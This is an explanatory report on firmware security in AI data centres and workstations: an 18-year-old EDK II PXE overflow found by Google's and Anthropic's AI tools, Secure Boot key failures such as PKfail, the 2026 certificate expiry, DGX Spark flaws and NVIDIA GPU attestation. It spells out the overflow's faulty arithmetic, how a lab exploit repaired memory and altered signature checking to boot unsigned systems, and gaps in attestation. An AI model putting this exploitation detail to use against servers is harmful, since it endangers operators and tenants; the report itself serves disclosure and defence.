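A server's firmware can look for an operating system on the server's own drive or, using the Preboot Execution Environment (PXE), on the network. In a network boot, the firmware starts the network card and asks for an address. Another machine replies with an address and the location of a boot file, which the firmware downloads and runs. That file is usually a small program that fetches the operating system.

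With PXE, an operator can keep one approved operating system image on a central machine for every server to fetch, since installing it by hand on a thousand servers would take far too long. SoS-VO's *PixieFail Flaws Impact PXE Network Boot in Enterprise Systems* calls the process critical for data centres and high-performance computing. According to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), data centres also use PXE to repair and reinstall servers, and many servers try the network first every time they power on. Such a server may run the PXE code at each restart even if it then loads the operating system from its own drive.

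Network boot happens before an operating system has loaded, so the firmware needs its own networking code. EDK II keeps that code in a package called NetworkPkg, which includes the faulty PXE driver.

### The wrong length calculation

Machines on a network send short error messages, called ICMP errors, when they can't deliver a packet. During a network boot, EDK II's driver copies each message piece by piece into a 504-byte field. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two mistakes in the copying loop.

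The first mistake affects how much the driver copies when a message is too long for the field:

correct amount = field size − bytes already copied

amount EDK II copied = bytes already copied + length of next piece − field size.

For example, suppose a field holds 10 bytes, 6 bytes have already been copied, and the next piece is 20 bytes long. The driver should copy the 4 bytes that fit and drop the rest. Instead, it copies 6 + 20 − 10 = 16 bytes, and the extra 12 overwrite whatever the firmware keeps next in memory.

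A message that is only slightly too long doesn't cause this damage. If the next piece is 5 bytes, the faulty formula gives 1, so the driver copies less than it could and loses a little text. That may be one reason the mistake went unnoticed for so long.

The second mistake is that, after copying each piece, the driver moves its write position forward by the total length copied so far instead of by that piece's length. After three 2-byte pieces, it should be at position 6, but it is at position 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, which is outside a 10-byte field.

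### A failed boot or a takeover

An attacker who sends an oversized error at the right moment can at least be sure of crashing the firmware, which prevents the server from starting. On a training cluster, that could stall a whole job, and engineers might well mistake it for a hardware fault.

Running code is harder because the attacker has to overwrite the right part of memory with the right values, which requires knowing the exact firmware build on the target. This would be a considerable obstacle in a company with many different machines, but it is a smaller one in an AI cluster, where most servers may run the same build. Someone who rents one of those servers as bare metal can look up its firmware version from the operating system.

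Faisal says that an attacker can exploit the flaw only from the local network, and only while a machine is booting over that network, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes. These periods add up in a large cluster. If 1,000 servers each network-boot once a month and take two minutes to do so, at least one server is exposed for up to 33 hours a month, and an intruder already inside the network can wait for one of these boots.

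Some GPU clouds have given customers access of this kind. In the 2025 DEF CON talk *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, Demirkapi described renting bare-metal GPU servers and finding that unencrypted PXE installation let one customer run code on another's machine. That attack predates the disclosure of CVE-2026-97631, but it shows that a provider's installation network can be open to its tenants.

### How Google got past Secure Boot

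Google's firmware security team built a working attack in its lab. The overflow damages memory that the firmware still needs, so the team's code first repaired the damage to keep the machine from crashing. It then altered the part of the running firmware that checks signatures. The machine booted an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on, "without complaint", as Google engineer Dan Holmes-Mitra put it.

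Google's attack didn't need a Secure Boot key, though attackers can also defeat Secure Boot through its keys. An attacker who controls the firmware that checks signatures can make it accept any software while the Secure Boot setting stays on.

The same reasoning suggests that measured boot could fail too, because altered firmware could send the TPM the hash of an approved system and boot a different one. The earlier measurements would look normal because the attacker changed the firmware only in memory, after the server had measured it. The reported test covered signatures but not measurements, so this is an inference from how measured boot works.

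A hardware root of trust that checks the boot firmware's flash chip wouldn't detect the attack either, because the copy on the chip is unchanged. But changes in memory disappear at the next restart, so an attacker who wants to keep access has to install something more lasting or attack again at the next network boot.

Operators who had turned Secure Boot off were already open to a simpler attack. PXE doesn't authenticate the machine that supplies the boot file, so an attacker on the same network can try to answer before the real boot server does. Without Secure Boot, the firmware runs whatever file it receives. The new flaw therefore matters most to operators who had turned Secure Boot on.

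### The two AI searches

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When | May 2026 | Early September 2026 |
| Tool | A review pipeline built on Gemini models | An unreleased research model, which Anthropic presents as Claude |
| Method | Cross-checked possible flaws, removed duplicates and tested whether an attacker could reach them | Read the code, without crash reports or testing tools |
| Evidence | Booted an unsigned system with Secure Boot on | Reproduced the flaw in a laboratory |
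| Also produced | A technical analysis | A fix, tests, versions of the fix for older code, and detection rules |

Google's pipeline filtered the candidates before any engineer saw them, and the engineers then built the attack. The attack is the stronger evidence of harm because it shows that an attacker could go from sending an oversized message to running an unsigned operating system.

Anthropic's model did more of the repair. According to Faisal, it examined how the copying loop would handle an abnormally large error message. Anthropic's researchers verified the model's fix before sending it to TianoCore, whose maintainers refined it. TianoCore's advisory credits Holmes-Mitra and Alex Matrosov of Anthropic. The two companies pooled their research and fixes.

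Anthropic says maintainers revised the code four times without noticing the flaw, and that security auditors and fuzzing projects, which feed software large amounts of malformed input, also missed it. This is good evidence that the models found something people had overlooked, but weaker evidence of how well AI searches work in general, because one success doesn't show how many false leads came with it. In Moore's AI-assisted study of BMCs, failed experiments far outnumbered confirmed findings.

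Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in U-Boot, an open-source bootloader that many BMCs use.

### Shared code without a maintainer

NetworkPkg has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. TianoCore ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages in February 2026, three months before Google's pipeline found the flaw.

The mistake was already 15 years old when the maintainer's post fell vacant, so the vacancy didn't cause it. Earlier maintainers hadn't caught it, and in November 2010 the faulty code was carried over into the part of the driver that handles IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. The first news reports dated the flaw from then and called it 16 years old. But a package without a maintainer has nobody whose job is to look for old mistakes or review an urgent fix.

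A clear warning about NetworkPkg had come in January 2024, when Quarkslab, a French security company, disclosed nine flaws in the package's IPv6 code under the name PixieFail. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could stop a machine from booting, read data from its memory, redirect its traffic or run code on it. Most of these attacks required access to the local network, though some could work from outside it.

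Quarkslab found the nine PixieFail flaws in what it called a "cursory inspection", according to SecurityWeek. This suggests that the package had never been thoroughly reviewed, or that earlier reviews had been poor. The claim that CVE-2026-97631 survived 18 years of audits may therefore overstate how closely the code had been checked. The copying mistake remained for almost three more years after PixieFail drew attention to the package.

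SecurityWeek lists Microsoft, Arm, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix Technologies among the companies that use NetworkPkg. The last three sell firmware to computer makers. Quarkslab's chief technology officer, Ivan Arce, confirmed that the PixieFail code was also in Project Mu, Microsoft's adaptation of EDK II. Each company benefits if somebody maintains the package but can leave the work to the others.

### How the flaw became public before the patches

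Security researchers usually report a serious flaw under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret while manufacturers prepare fixes. TianoCore's *Reporting Security Issues* warns members of its security group that they may be removed for sharing an unfixed flaw through open-source code or unencrypted email before the embargo ends.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The wrong length calculation enters EDK II |
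| May 2026 | Google's pipeline finds it |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic's model finds it |
| 15 October 2026 | TianoCore merges the fix |
| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| 11–13 November 2026 | Dates on HPE's fixed firmware |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic publishes its account |

This flaw became public before many server makers had firmware ready. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) describes it as leaked. Even without a leak, the fix could have revealed the flaw. EDK II's code is public, so from 15 October, a week before the advisory, anyone could compare the old and new versions and see which calculation had changed.

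HPE's dates show how a working embargo can help a vendor prepare fixes before disclosure. For the MegaRAC flaw, HPE had dated its fixed firmware well before AMI's public release. For the 2026 network-boot flaw, HPE's earliest fixed build was dated 20 days after the advisory. The products and suppliers differ, so the embargo may not explain the whole gap. With PixieFail, AMI had about five months to prepare. It was notified on 3 August 2023, according to Sarvepalli's notice for CERT/CC.

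In late November, Google published *PXEcute*, a technical analysis whose title refers to "the new reality of firmware embargoes". An embargo protects owners only while nobody outside it knows about the flaw. If one company's AI can find a flaw by reading public code, another's probably can too, and an attacker with a capable model has no reason to respect the embargo. According to Faisal, Anthropic makes a similar point about the two discoveries, warning that others with similar tools could have found the same flaw.

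Faisal describes the discoveries as weeks apart, but according to The Hacker News' dates they were about four months apart. The longer gap makes the two finds look less like a coincidence of timing. It also means that at least one AI system could find the flaw five months before TianoCore merged a fix, and many server owners were still waiting for firmware after the merge.

The two companies coordinated the disclosure through Akrites, which the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation set up in 2026 to handle flaws found by AI. A body like this can spare an understaffed project from dealing with every reporter and manufacturer separately, but an outsider could still find the same flaw.

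### Patches and attacks by early December

HPE's fixed builds were available by mid-November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). At the start of December, other makers were still releasing updates one model at a time. Anthropic was working with AMI, Insyde, AMD, Intel, Dell and Supermicro, and warned in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines.

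ThreatRoundup said on 2 December that nobody had reported an attack using the flaw and that CISA hadn't added it to the KEV catalog. It also noted reports of public exploit code in three GitHub repositories, though some of that code may only crash a machine. The lack of reported attacks is only modest reassurance, because an attack during start-up would be hard to notice when the security software that might record it isn't running yet.

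Every EDK II release before the fix contained the flaw, and the CVE record lists releases up to August 2026 as affected. Owners could easily misjudge whether they are affected, because TianoCore's advisory named the EDK II development code as of 14 September 2026. Based on that wording, EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) incorrectly describes the flaw as exposing systems running one specific development build. As with MegaRAC, an owner needs the server maker's own list of fixed versions.

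After PixieFail, Sarvepalli suggested replacing PXE with UEFI HTTPS Boot, which downloads the operating system over an encrypted connection and can check the boot server's identity. This should avoid the faulty PXE driver if the operator also turns PXE off. However, EDK II's HTTPS boot code is in NetworkPkg, the same unmaintained package as the PXE driver.

### Whether faster discovery helps

A flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look months before most servers have the fix. Whether publication leaves owners better off depends largely on how likely attackers were to find the flaw themselves.

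A simple calculation with invented numbers makes the trade-off clearer. Let *a* be the monthly risk of attack while the flaw is secret, and *b* the monthly risk once it is public but unpatched. Suppose the servers have 60 months of service left. If defenders publish at once, makers need five months to prepare firmware and owners need one more to install it. Under an embargo, the makers do their five months of work in secret. The total risk is then

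- 60*a* if defenders never find the flaw
- 6*b* if they publish it at once
- 5*a* + *b* if they keep it secret until the firmware is ready.

With *b* fixed at 20, the results are as follows.

| | Attackers unlikely to find it (*a* = 1) | Attackers likely to find it (*a* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders never find it | 60 | 600 |
| Published at once | 120 | 120 |
| Published after an embargo | 25 | 70 |

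In the first column, publishing at once is worse than never finding the flaw, but in the second it is far better. AI tools that can read source code make the second column's situation more likely, because attackers can use them too. This gives defenders more reason to search old code first, and it makes embargoes less valuable, though they still help. If the flaw becomes known before the embargo ends, the result moves from the bottom row towards the middle one. Something like this seems to have happened with CVE-2026-97631.

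The calculation covers only one flaw. If models find hundreds, the firms that build and test firmware may not keep up, and the six months could become much longer. On an Eclypsium podcast, one speaker argued that AI may speed up discovery more than repair. The hosts also discussed how makers bundle fixes into large updates, so an owner who needs a few repairs must also accept new settings and possible compatibility problems.

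Anthropic's model wrote the fix, its tests and the versions for older code. This probably saved time, since the package had no maintainer, and TianoCore merged the fix about six weeks after Anthropic began its analysis. But server makers still had to do their own testing, and operators still had to restart their machines.

Disclosure lets owners act before the fixed firmware arrives. They can turn off network booting on running servers and turn it back on only to reinstall a machine, on a network that customers and ordinary office computers can't reach. Operators whose servers have no local copy of the operating system can't do this, so they have to rely on isolating the boot network until they install the fix.

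## Secure Boot keys and firmware on AI workstations

Developers also build and test AI systems on workstations, which can hold source code, login credentials for larger systems and sometimes model weights. These machines boot with the same kind of UEFI firmware as servers, but often nobody is responsible for updating it.

### Firmware flaws in NVIDIA's DGX Spark

The DGX Spark is a desktop computer for AI developers, built around NVIDIA's GB10 chip. In November 2025 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in the DGX Spark's firmware, according to Rewterz's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Flaws Enable RCE and DoS Attacks* (2025). NVIDIA's offensive security team, which had earlier studied AMI's BMC firmware, found the flaws in components called SROOT and OSROOT and in the controls on hardware resources.

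According to NVD's *CVE-2025-33187 Detail*, the most severe DGX Spark flaw let an attacker with privileged access reach protected areas of the chip. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, and the next two as 8.0 and 7.8. One of the least severe, an SROOT flaw, could only crash the machine. In its *Security Bulletin* (2025), NVIDIA told owners to get the firmware fixes by updating DGX OS, the Spark's Linux operating system, to the latest version, OTA0. No attacks had been reported, according to heise online's *Nvidia DGX Spark, NeMo*.

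Attackers can get privileged access more easily on a workstation than on a server, because developers often administer their own machines. A malicious program that a developer installs with administrator rights already has that access.

The next disclosure, in May 2026, was about a key that NVIDIA had copied from its base software image to many machines. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) says the fix prevents "host impersonation" and lists an HP notice that identifies the duplicate as an SSH key. A computer uses such a key to prove its identity to people who log in remotely, so anyone who extracted it from one Spark could impersonate another with the same key. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24218* (2026) lists versions before OTA0 as affected. Owners who had installed the November update were apparently protected six months before NVIDIA disclosed the problem.

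NVIDIA disclosed at least four more firmware flaws on 25 August 2026:

| Flaw | Where | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47626 | System firmware | Write outside the intended memory and possibly run code |
| CVE-2026-24262 | UEFI firmware | The same |
| CVE-2026-24263 | System firmware | Trigger a memory error and possibly gain privileges |
| CVE-2026-24225 | Standalone MM, an isolated environment for firmware services | Read protected information |

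INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) scores the first flaw at 8.2. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24262* (2026) lists no known exploitation of the second and describes an attack that can't be automated but would have total impact if it succeeded. Stack.watch's *Null Ptr Deref in NVIDIA DGX Spark Firmware Enables Priv Escalation* (2026) and its page on the fourth flaw, *Out-of-Bounds Read in NVIDIA DGX Spark MM Firmware Disclosure* (2026), both describe attacks that require local access and high privileges. Owners need version 1.110.13 or later, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026).

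Owners may not hear about these updates. One owner wrote in *Security Bulletin*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that they had found the May disclosure by chance and were surprised nobody had mentioned it on the forum. NVIDIA replied that it doesn't automatically repost its bulletins there.

### The chain of Secure Boot keys

Secure Boot depends on four stores of keys in a computer's firmware. Microsoft (2025) describes them as a hierarchy in which each level controls changes to the one below.

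| Store | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One key, normally the manufacturer's | Whoever has its private half |
| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | Keys belonging to Microsoft and the manufacturer | The holder of the platform key |
| Allowed list (db) | Trusted signers, and hashes of individual programs | The holder of any key-exchange key |
| Revoked list (dbx) | Signers and programs that the firmware must reject | The holder of any key-exchange key |

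Before running a boot loader or a card's expansion ROM, the firmware checks that it has a match in the allowed list and none in the revoked list. Linux usually starts through shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft signs with its key for other companies' software. Most PCs already trust that key. Shim then checks the next stage of the Linux boot process.

A stolen key does more damage the higher it sits in the hierarchy. Someone with a signing key on the allowed list can approve programs until someone revokes the key, while someone with the platform key can replace everything below it, including the revoked list. An attacker who takes over the firmware that does the checking, as Google did with the network-boot flaw, needs none of these keys.

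### PKfail and the test keys that shipped

In July 2024 Binarly disclosed that hundreds of computer models had a platform key meant only for development. AMI includes a test key in the sample firmware it supplies to manufacturers, who are supposed to replace it with their own. Many didn't, although the certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that no automatic check kept keys with such names out of finished products.

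Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports that someone, probably an employee of a contract manufacturer, published the private half of one test key on GitHub in an encrypted file with a four-character password. An attacker with this key and privileged access to an affected machine can add a new key-exchange key and use it to put their own signer on the allowed list. The machine will then start the attacker's code with Secure Boot still on. Binarly demonstrated this on fully updated copies of Windows 11 and Ubuntu.

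Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found an untrusted platform key in more than 10% of them. Among images from the latest four years, the share was 8%. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024, covered almost 900 devices and contained 22 different untrusted keys.

Binarly also let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 uploaded images, or 7.8%. The paper gives 8.5% because it divides by the 9,304 safe images instead of the total. The uploads aren't a random sample, but they included firmware from enterprise servers, medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

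The leaked key was in 230 of the 791 images. Machines using those images were at immediate risk. Attacking the others would require a private key that Binarly hadn't found in public, but they were still at some risk because AMI had shared its test keys with many companies. Another 61 images had a test key from Insyde, one of AMI's competitors. That key dated from 2011, but some of the images were for products still on sale in 2024.

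AMI told CERT/CC that it provides test keys only for development. Phoenix Technologies said that at least one customer of every independent firmware vendor had failed to replace a test key. Dell's own code replaced AMI's key during start-up on only some product lines, and the XPS 8960 desktop had no such code.

The disclosure seems to have stopped new cases. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) found a sharp fall in affected devices after July 2024 and none among products released in the first months of 2025. Machines already sold keep the test key until somebody replaces it. Intel said its affected products were out of support, so their owners can't expect a firmware update. However, Microsoft and its partners have published a tool that installs a new platform key.

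Owners can't always replace a compromised key. They can't replace the one behind Intel's Boot Guard, for example, because the manufacturer permanently fuses its hash into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025. They also report that AMD processors checked updates to their internal code with an example key from a NIST publication. Google's researchers used that key to forge updates that the processors accepted.

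### What expired in 2026

Nearly every Windows PC sold since 2012 has trusted the same few Microsoft certificates, which Microsoft issued in 2011. They all expired in 2026.

| 2011 certificate | Expiry date | What Microsoft signed with it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists | KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' boot loaders and expansion ROMs | UEFI CA 2023 and Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
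| Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Computers with only the old certificates still start because firmware generally doesn't check whether a certificate has expired. This is also why PCs on sale in 2024 could use an Insyde test key whose certificate had expired in 2012. Expiry still matters because Microsoft no longer signs anything new with the old keys.

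Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says ordinary Windows updates continue to install on PCs whose Secure Boot certificates have expired. These PCs can't receive new versions of the Windows boot loader, fixes for flaws in the early boot process or additions to the revocation list. Secure Boot still blocks previously known threats, so Microsoft advises owners not to turn it off.

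New revocations are still necessary. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (July 2026) reported that 11 old versions of shim still had valid signatures and could be used to bypass Secure Boot. A PC that can't update its revocation list will accept any similar program discovered later.

fwupd's *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates* warns that older Linux installation media may not start on new computers that trust only the 2023 certificates. Future versions of shim, signed only with the new key, won't start on older computers that lack the 2023 certificates. Expansion ROMs could have the same problem, so a new graphics card might fail to start properly in an old workstation.

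Microsoft needs PC manufacturers' help to complete the change. It can prepare a single update to the allowed list that works on every PC with its key-exchange key, but to replace the key-exchange key itself, each manufacturer must sign the new one with its own platform key. The Linux news site LWN reported that at least one manufacturer had lost the private half of its platform key. Its customers would need a new platform key first, and the Linux developer Hughes called replacing that key "a terrible idea from an attestation point of view". Measured boot records the Secure Boot keys, so a new platform key changes the measurements that a verifier checks.

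### How the replacement went

Microsoft began adding the new Secure Boot certificates to its monthly Windows updates in January 2026, starting with PC models it was confident could accept them, according to Microsoft's *Updates and announcements* (2026). Installing the certificates caused the worst reported problems, many of which involved BitLocker, which encrypts a Windows PC's disk.

BitLocker can have the TPM release the disk's key only if the start-up measurements match the values from when the disk was locked. One TPM register records the Secure Boot settings, including the certificates, so changing a certificate changes the register. If Windows hasn't prepared for the new value, the PC asks for a recovery key. HP's April 2026 firmware updates could corrupt this measurement, so some PCs asked for the recovery key at every restart. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11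 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) reported that HP acknowledged the fault and released new firmware.

On 15 July, Microsoft and 11 other manufacturers answered administrators' questions online. One administrator, who managed more than 7,000 HP computers, said that forcing the certificate update on a test model still caused recovery prompts with the latest firmware. The previous version didn't cause them, but going back to it on thousands of PCs would have been very disruptive. Another administrator had about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new allowed list but not the new key-exchange key. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reported that neither case had a confirmed solution when the session closed.

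Some older computers may never get the certificates. One HP customer said the company had removed certain 2018 models from its list of supported devices because their firmware storage was too small. Workstations assembled from retail parts also had problems. In tests Windows Latest published in March, some ASUS boards accepted the new revocation list only with Secure Boot temporarily turned off, and nearly every ASRock system needed its keys reset manually.

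These reports can't show how often updates fail, because administrators whose updates worked had little reason to post. Microsoft (2026) says the certificates install automatically on "the vast majority of PCs". It had also paused the update on some models with known faults and blocked it on others that couldn't support it.

### Update routes and the parts they miss

Linux users get the certificates mainly through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service (LVFS), where manufacturers upload firmware, and fwupd, the program that downloads and installs it. Ubuntu's *[SRU] fwupd backports for KEK and db updates* says all the major Linux distributions agreed to use this route.

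| Route | What it delivers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Update | Microsoft's certificates and revocations, and some manufacturers' firmware | The newest boot firmware, and PCs that need it before they can accept the certificates |
| LVFS and fwupd | Certificates, revocations and firmware that manufacturers have uploaded | Parts for which nobody has uploaded firmware |
| Manufacturer's own tools | The newest boot firmware for that company's models | Models out of support, and often parts from other companies |

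fwupd's developers count more than 10 million installations of revoked-list updates from LVFS, with a success rate above 99%. Key-exchange keys are harder to update because fwupd needs a separately signed file from each manufacturer. fwupd can also fail to install an update if the firmware's storage is too full, although the developers' tests suggest that the computer still starts.

Update coverage can be patchy. In the openSUSE forum thread *Help with this Invalid settings from fwupd*, the user malcolmlewis posted fwupd's results for a Dell Precision workstation. Its boot firmware and revoked list were current, but fwupd had no updates for the solid-state drive, the TPM, the allowed list or the key-exchange keys. No graphics card appeared in the results. "No updates available" can mean that LVFS has nothing for a part, even if its maker has released newer firmware elsewhere.

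HP's representative made a similar point about Windows at the July session. According to Microsoft's record, he warned that Windows Update may not have the latest boot firmware, which HP provides through its own tools. The latest firmware also adds the 2023 certificates to the default lists on HP's business PCs from 2019 onwards. Resetting the Secure Boot keys restores the default lists, so a reset would undo the certificate update on a PC whose defaults contain only the 2011 certificates.

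### What a workstation can prove about its firmware

fwupd can also rate a computer's firmware security. Its documentation shows an older Lenovo P50 failing the check of the allowed list because the new certificates are missing, while a newer P16v passes. This helps an owner find neglected machines, but the program runs on the computer it is checking, so an attacker who controls the operating system could fake the result.

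TPM attestation gives stronger evidence. It would reveal a changed platform key or an extra signer on the allowed list if the verifier had the correct reference values. It wouldn't expose a PKfail machine still using its original test key unless the verifier was configured to reject that key.

The TPM's measurements can include a graphics card's expansion ROM, but not the firmware that runs inside the card. NVIDIA designed its GPU attestation for data-centre products, and workstation GPUs generally have no equivalent. Workstation owners have to rely on the card's own signature checks and on the version number it reports.

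## How an NVIDIA GPU proves which firmware it runs

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can give a customer signed evidence of which firmware they run. This process, called attestation, is part of NVIDIA's confidential computing system, which began with the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and continues in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). It is most useful to customers who rent GPUs in another company's building. The system's threat model assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system, boot firmware and BMC. Such an attacker could try to put different firmware on a GPU, and attestation should reveal the change before the customer sends the GPU any data.

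NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs prove which firmware they run. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They recorded what NVIDIA's software sent to an H100 and compared the results with the company's patents.

### From power-on to running firmware

Besides its thousands of arithmetic units, a GPU has several small processors that manage and protect it. The first to start on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* calls it the GPU's internal root of trust. It starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host, and its first code is in read-only memory that nobody can alter. The GPU then boots in this order:

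1. The FSP's read-only code checks the signature on the FSP's own updatable firmware. On some boards an external root of trust checks that firmware as well.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running on the host's CPU, puts two more firmware images in memory. It sends the FSP the first image's location, hash and signature, along with a public key.
3. The FSP checks the first image, a small loader called the first mutable code, and starts it.
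4. The loader checks the second image and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's memory and other resources.

The public key in step 2 arrives in the same message as the signature. An attacker could send their own key with a matching signature, so the FSP must have some independent record of which keys NVIDIA approves. The kernel documentation doesn't describe that record.

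Ampere GPUs, the previous generation, also checked signatures at start-up, but they had no FSP. The driver extracted code from the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board, and guided the GPU through several stages on two processors. One of these, the security processor SEC2, verified a program that then loaded the GSP's firmware. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver waits for the FSP to finish its own start-up and then sends it one message, so software on the host, which an attacker may control, directs fewer of the steps.

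SEC2 still exists in the newer GPUs, where it decrypts data and checks signed commands. Its role in start-up is less clear. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 isn't involved on either generation, but Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that can start a Blackwell GPU's GSP through SEC2. NVIDIA's own descriptions also differ on whether the FSP or SEC2 produces the attestation report. A customer has to trust both processors anyway, so the answer doesn't change what a report proves.

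### What the GPU signs

During manufacture, NVIDIA permanently fuses a unique secret, the device identity key, into each GPU and issues a certificate for that key. The GPU signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at start-up from the fused secret and measurements of its early firmware. If that firmware changes, the attestation key changes too.

Two signed statements connect the report to the chip:

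certificate = Sign(device identity key; public attestation key, *f*)

report = Sign(attestation key; *n*, *v*, *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*₆₄)

Here *f* identifies the early firmware, *n* is a random number from the verifier, and *v* gives the driver and VBIOS versions. The 64 values of *m* are measurements, each a hash of some firmware or settings. The GPU measures only its firmware and a selection of important settings, because hashing every register and all of its memory would take too long and NVIDIA couldn't predict the correct result.

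The verifier can be a program inside the customer's virtual machine or a service elsewhere. The procedure is as follows:

1. The verifier picks a new 32-byte random number and requests a report through the driver.
2. The GPU returns the signed report.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, in which each one vouches for the next, from NVIDIA's root certificate down to the attestation key. Three of the five come from the driver, which an attacker may have altered, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy.
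4. It asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of the certificates.
5. It checks the report's signature, the random number, and whether *f* in the certificate agrees with the report.
6. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the reported driver and VBIOS versions, checks the signatures on those files, and compares them with the measurements.

If every check succeeds, the customer can set the GPU to a ready state and start using it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a separate result for each check. The results also include whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off, since debugging could expose a customer's data.

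### A stale report, a revoked key and an old hash

Suppose that version 8 of a GPU's VBIOS has the hash C4, and that version 7, which has a serious flaw, has the hash 91. The verifier sends the random number 5830. (Real hashes and random numbers are far longer.)

| Case | Number in report | Version and hash | Status at NVIDIA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date GPU | 5830 | 8, C4 | Good | Passes |
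| Stale report | 2217 | 8, C4 | Good | Fails because the number is wrong |
| Stolen key | 5830 | 8, C4 | Key revoked | Fails at the revocation check |
| Outdated firmware | 5830 | 7, 91 | Version 7 revoked | Fails at the revocation check |

An attacker could also send a stale report by saving a genuine one on Monday, installing firmware version 7 on Tuesday and then sending Monday's report to the verifier. The attacker can't change the report's nonce from 2217 to 5830 without invalidating the signature.

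Someone with a stolen key can forge a report without having the GPU. Only the revocation check catches the forgery, and only after NVIDIA has learned of the theft. The later section on forged reports covers *TEE.fail*, an attack on such keys.

The outdated firmware is the least obvious case because its hash is correct. The verifier looks up the reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, and 91 is the right hash for version 7, so a verifier that only compared hashes would accept it. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service says the company generates the reference-value files as part of each driver and VBIOS build. A sample listing from the IETF, an internet standards body, shows a separate file for each version, including an older Hopper driver.

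NVIDIA can reject an old version by revoking the certificate on that version's reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the driver or VBIOS then "is no longer usable" and the user must switch to another version. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result. An attacker who controls the driver can't pass an old version off as a newer one, because the verifier compares the version the driver gives with the one in the signed report.

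NVIDIA's verifier checks certificate expiry, so it also stops accepting old firmware versions when their certificates expire. UEFI firmware generally ignores expiry dates, as the replacement of the Secure Boot certificates showed. In Intel's (2026) sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027, while the GPU's own certificate lasts until 9999. But expiry is too slow to deal with a newly discovered flaw.

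The result includes the version numbers, so a customer who doesn't want to wait for NVIDIA can set a minimum version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says the company doesn't support downgrading Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier in confidential computing. This may mean that the GPU refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help with any problems.

### Encrypting the connection

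The driver uses SPDM to fetch the measurements from the GPU and to agree with it on encryption keys. The exchange happens before the GSP's main firmware starts. It gives both sides a shared secret that nobody watching the connection can work out, and they derive all their other keys from it.

An H100 has 44 of these keys. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic to SEC2. The other 32 are for the copy engines, which move large amounts of data, with separate keys for each engine and direction. Separate keys limit how much an attacker could read with a single stolen key. Each side also changes an input to the encryption after every message, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker resends.

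The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the owner of the physical machine can't read it. The GPU can't read that memory either. To send data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The host can read the buffer but doesn't have the keys to decrypt the data. The data in the GPU's memory isn't encrypted, because the GPU needs it in plain form to do arithmetic.

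### The driver and other gaps

According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the "driver" reference values cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver itself runs on the CPU, so NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The user who asked the question had loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver while testing attestation on a Hopper GPU, and verification still passed.

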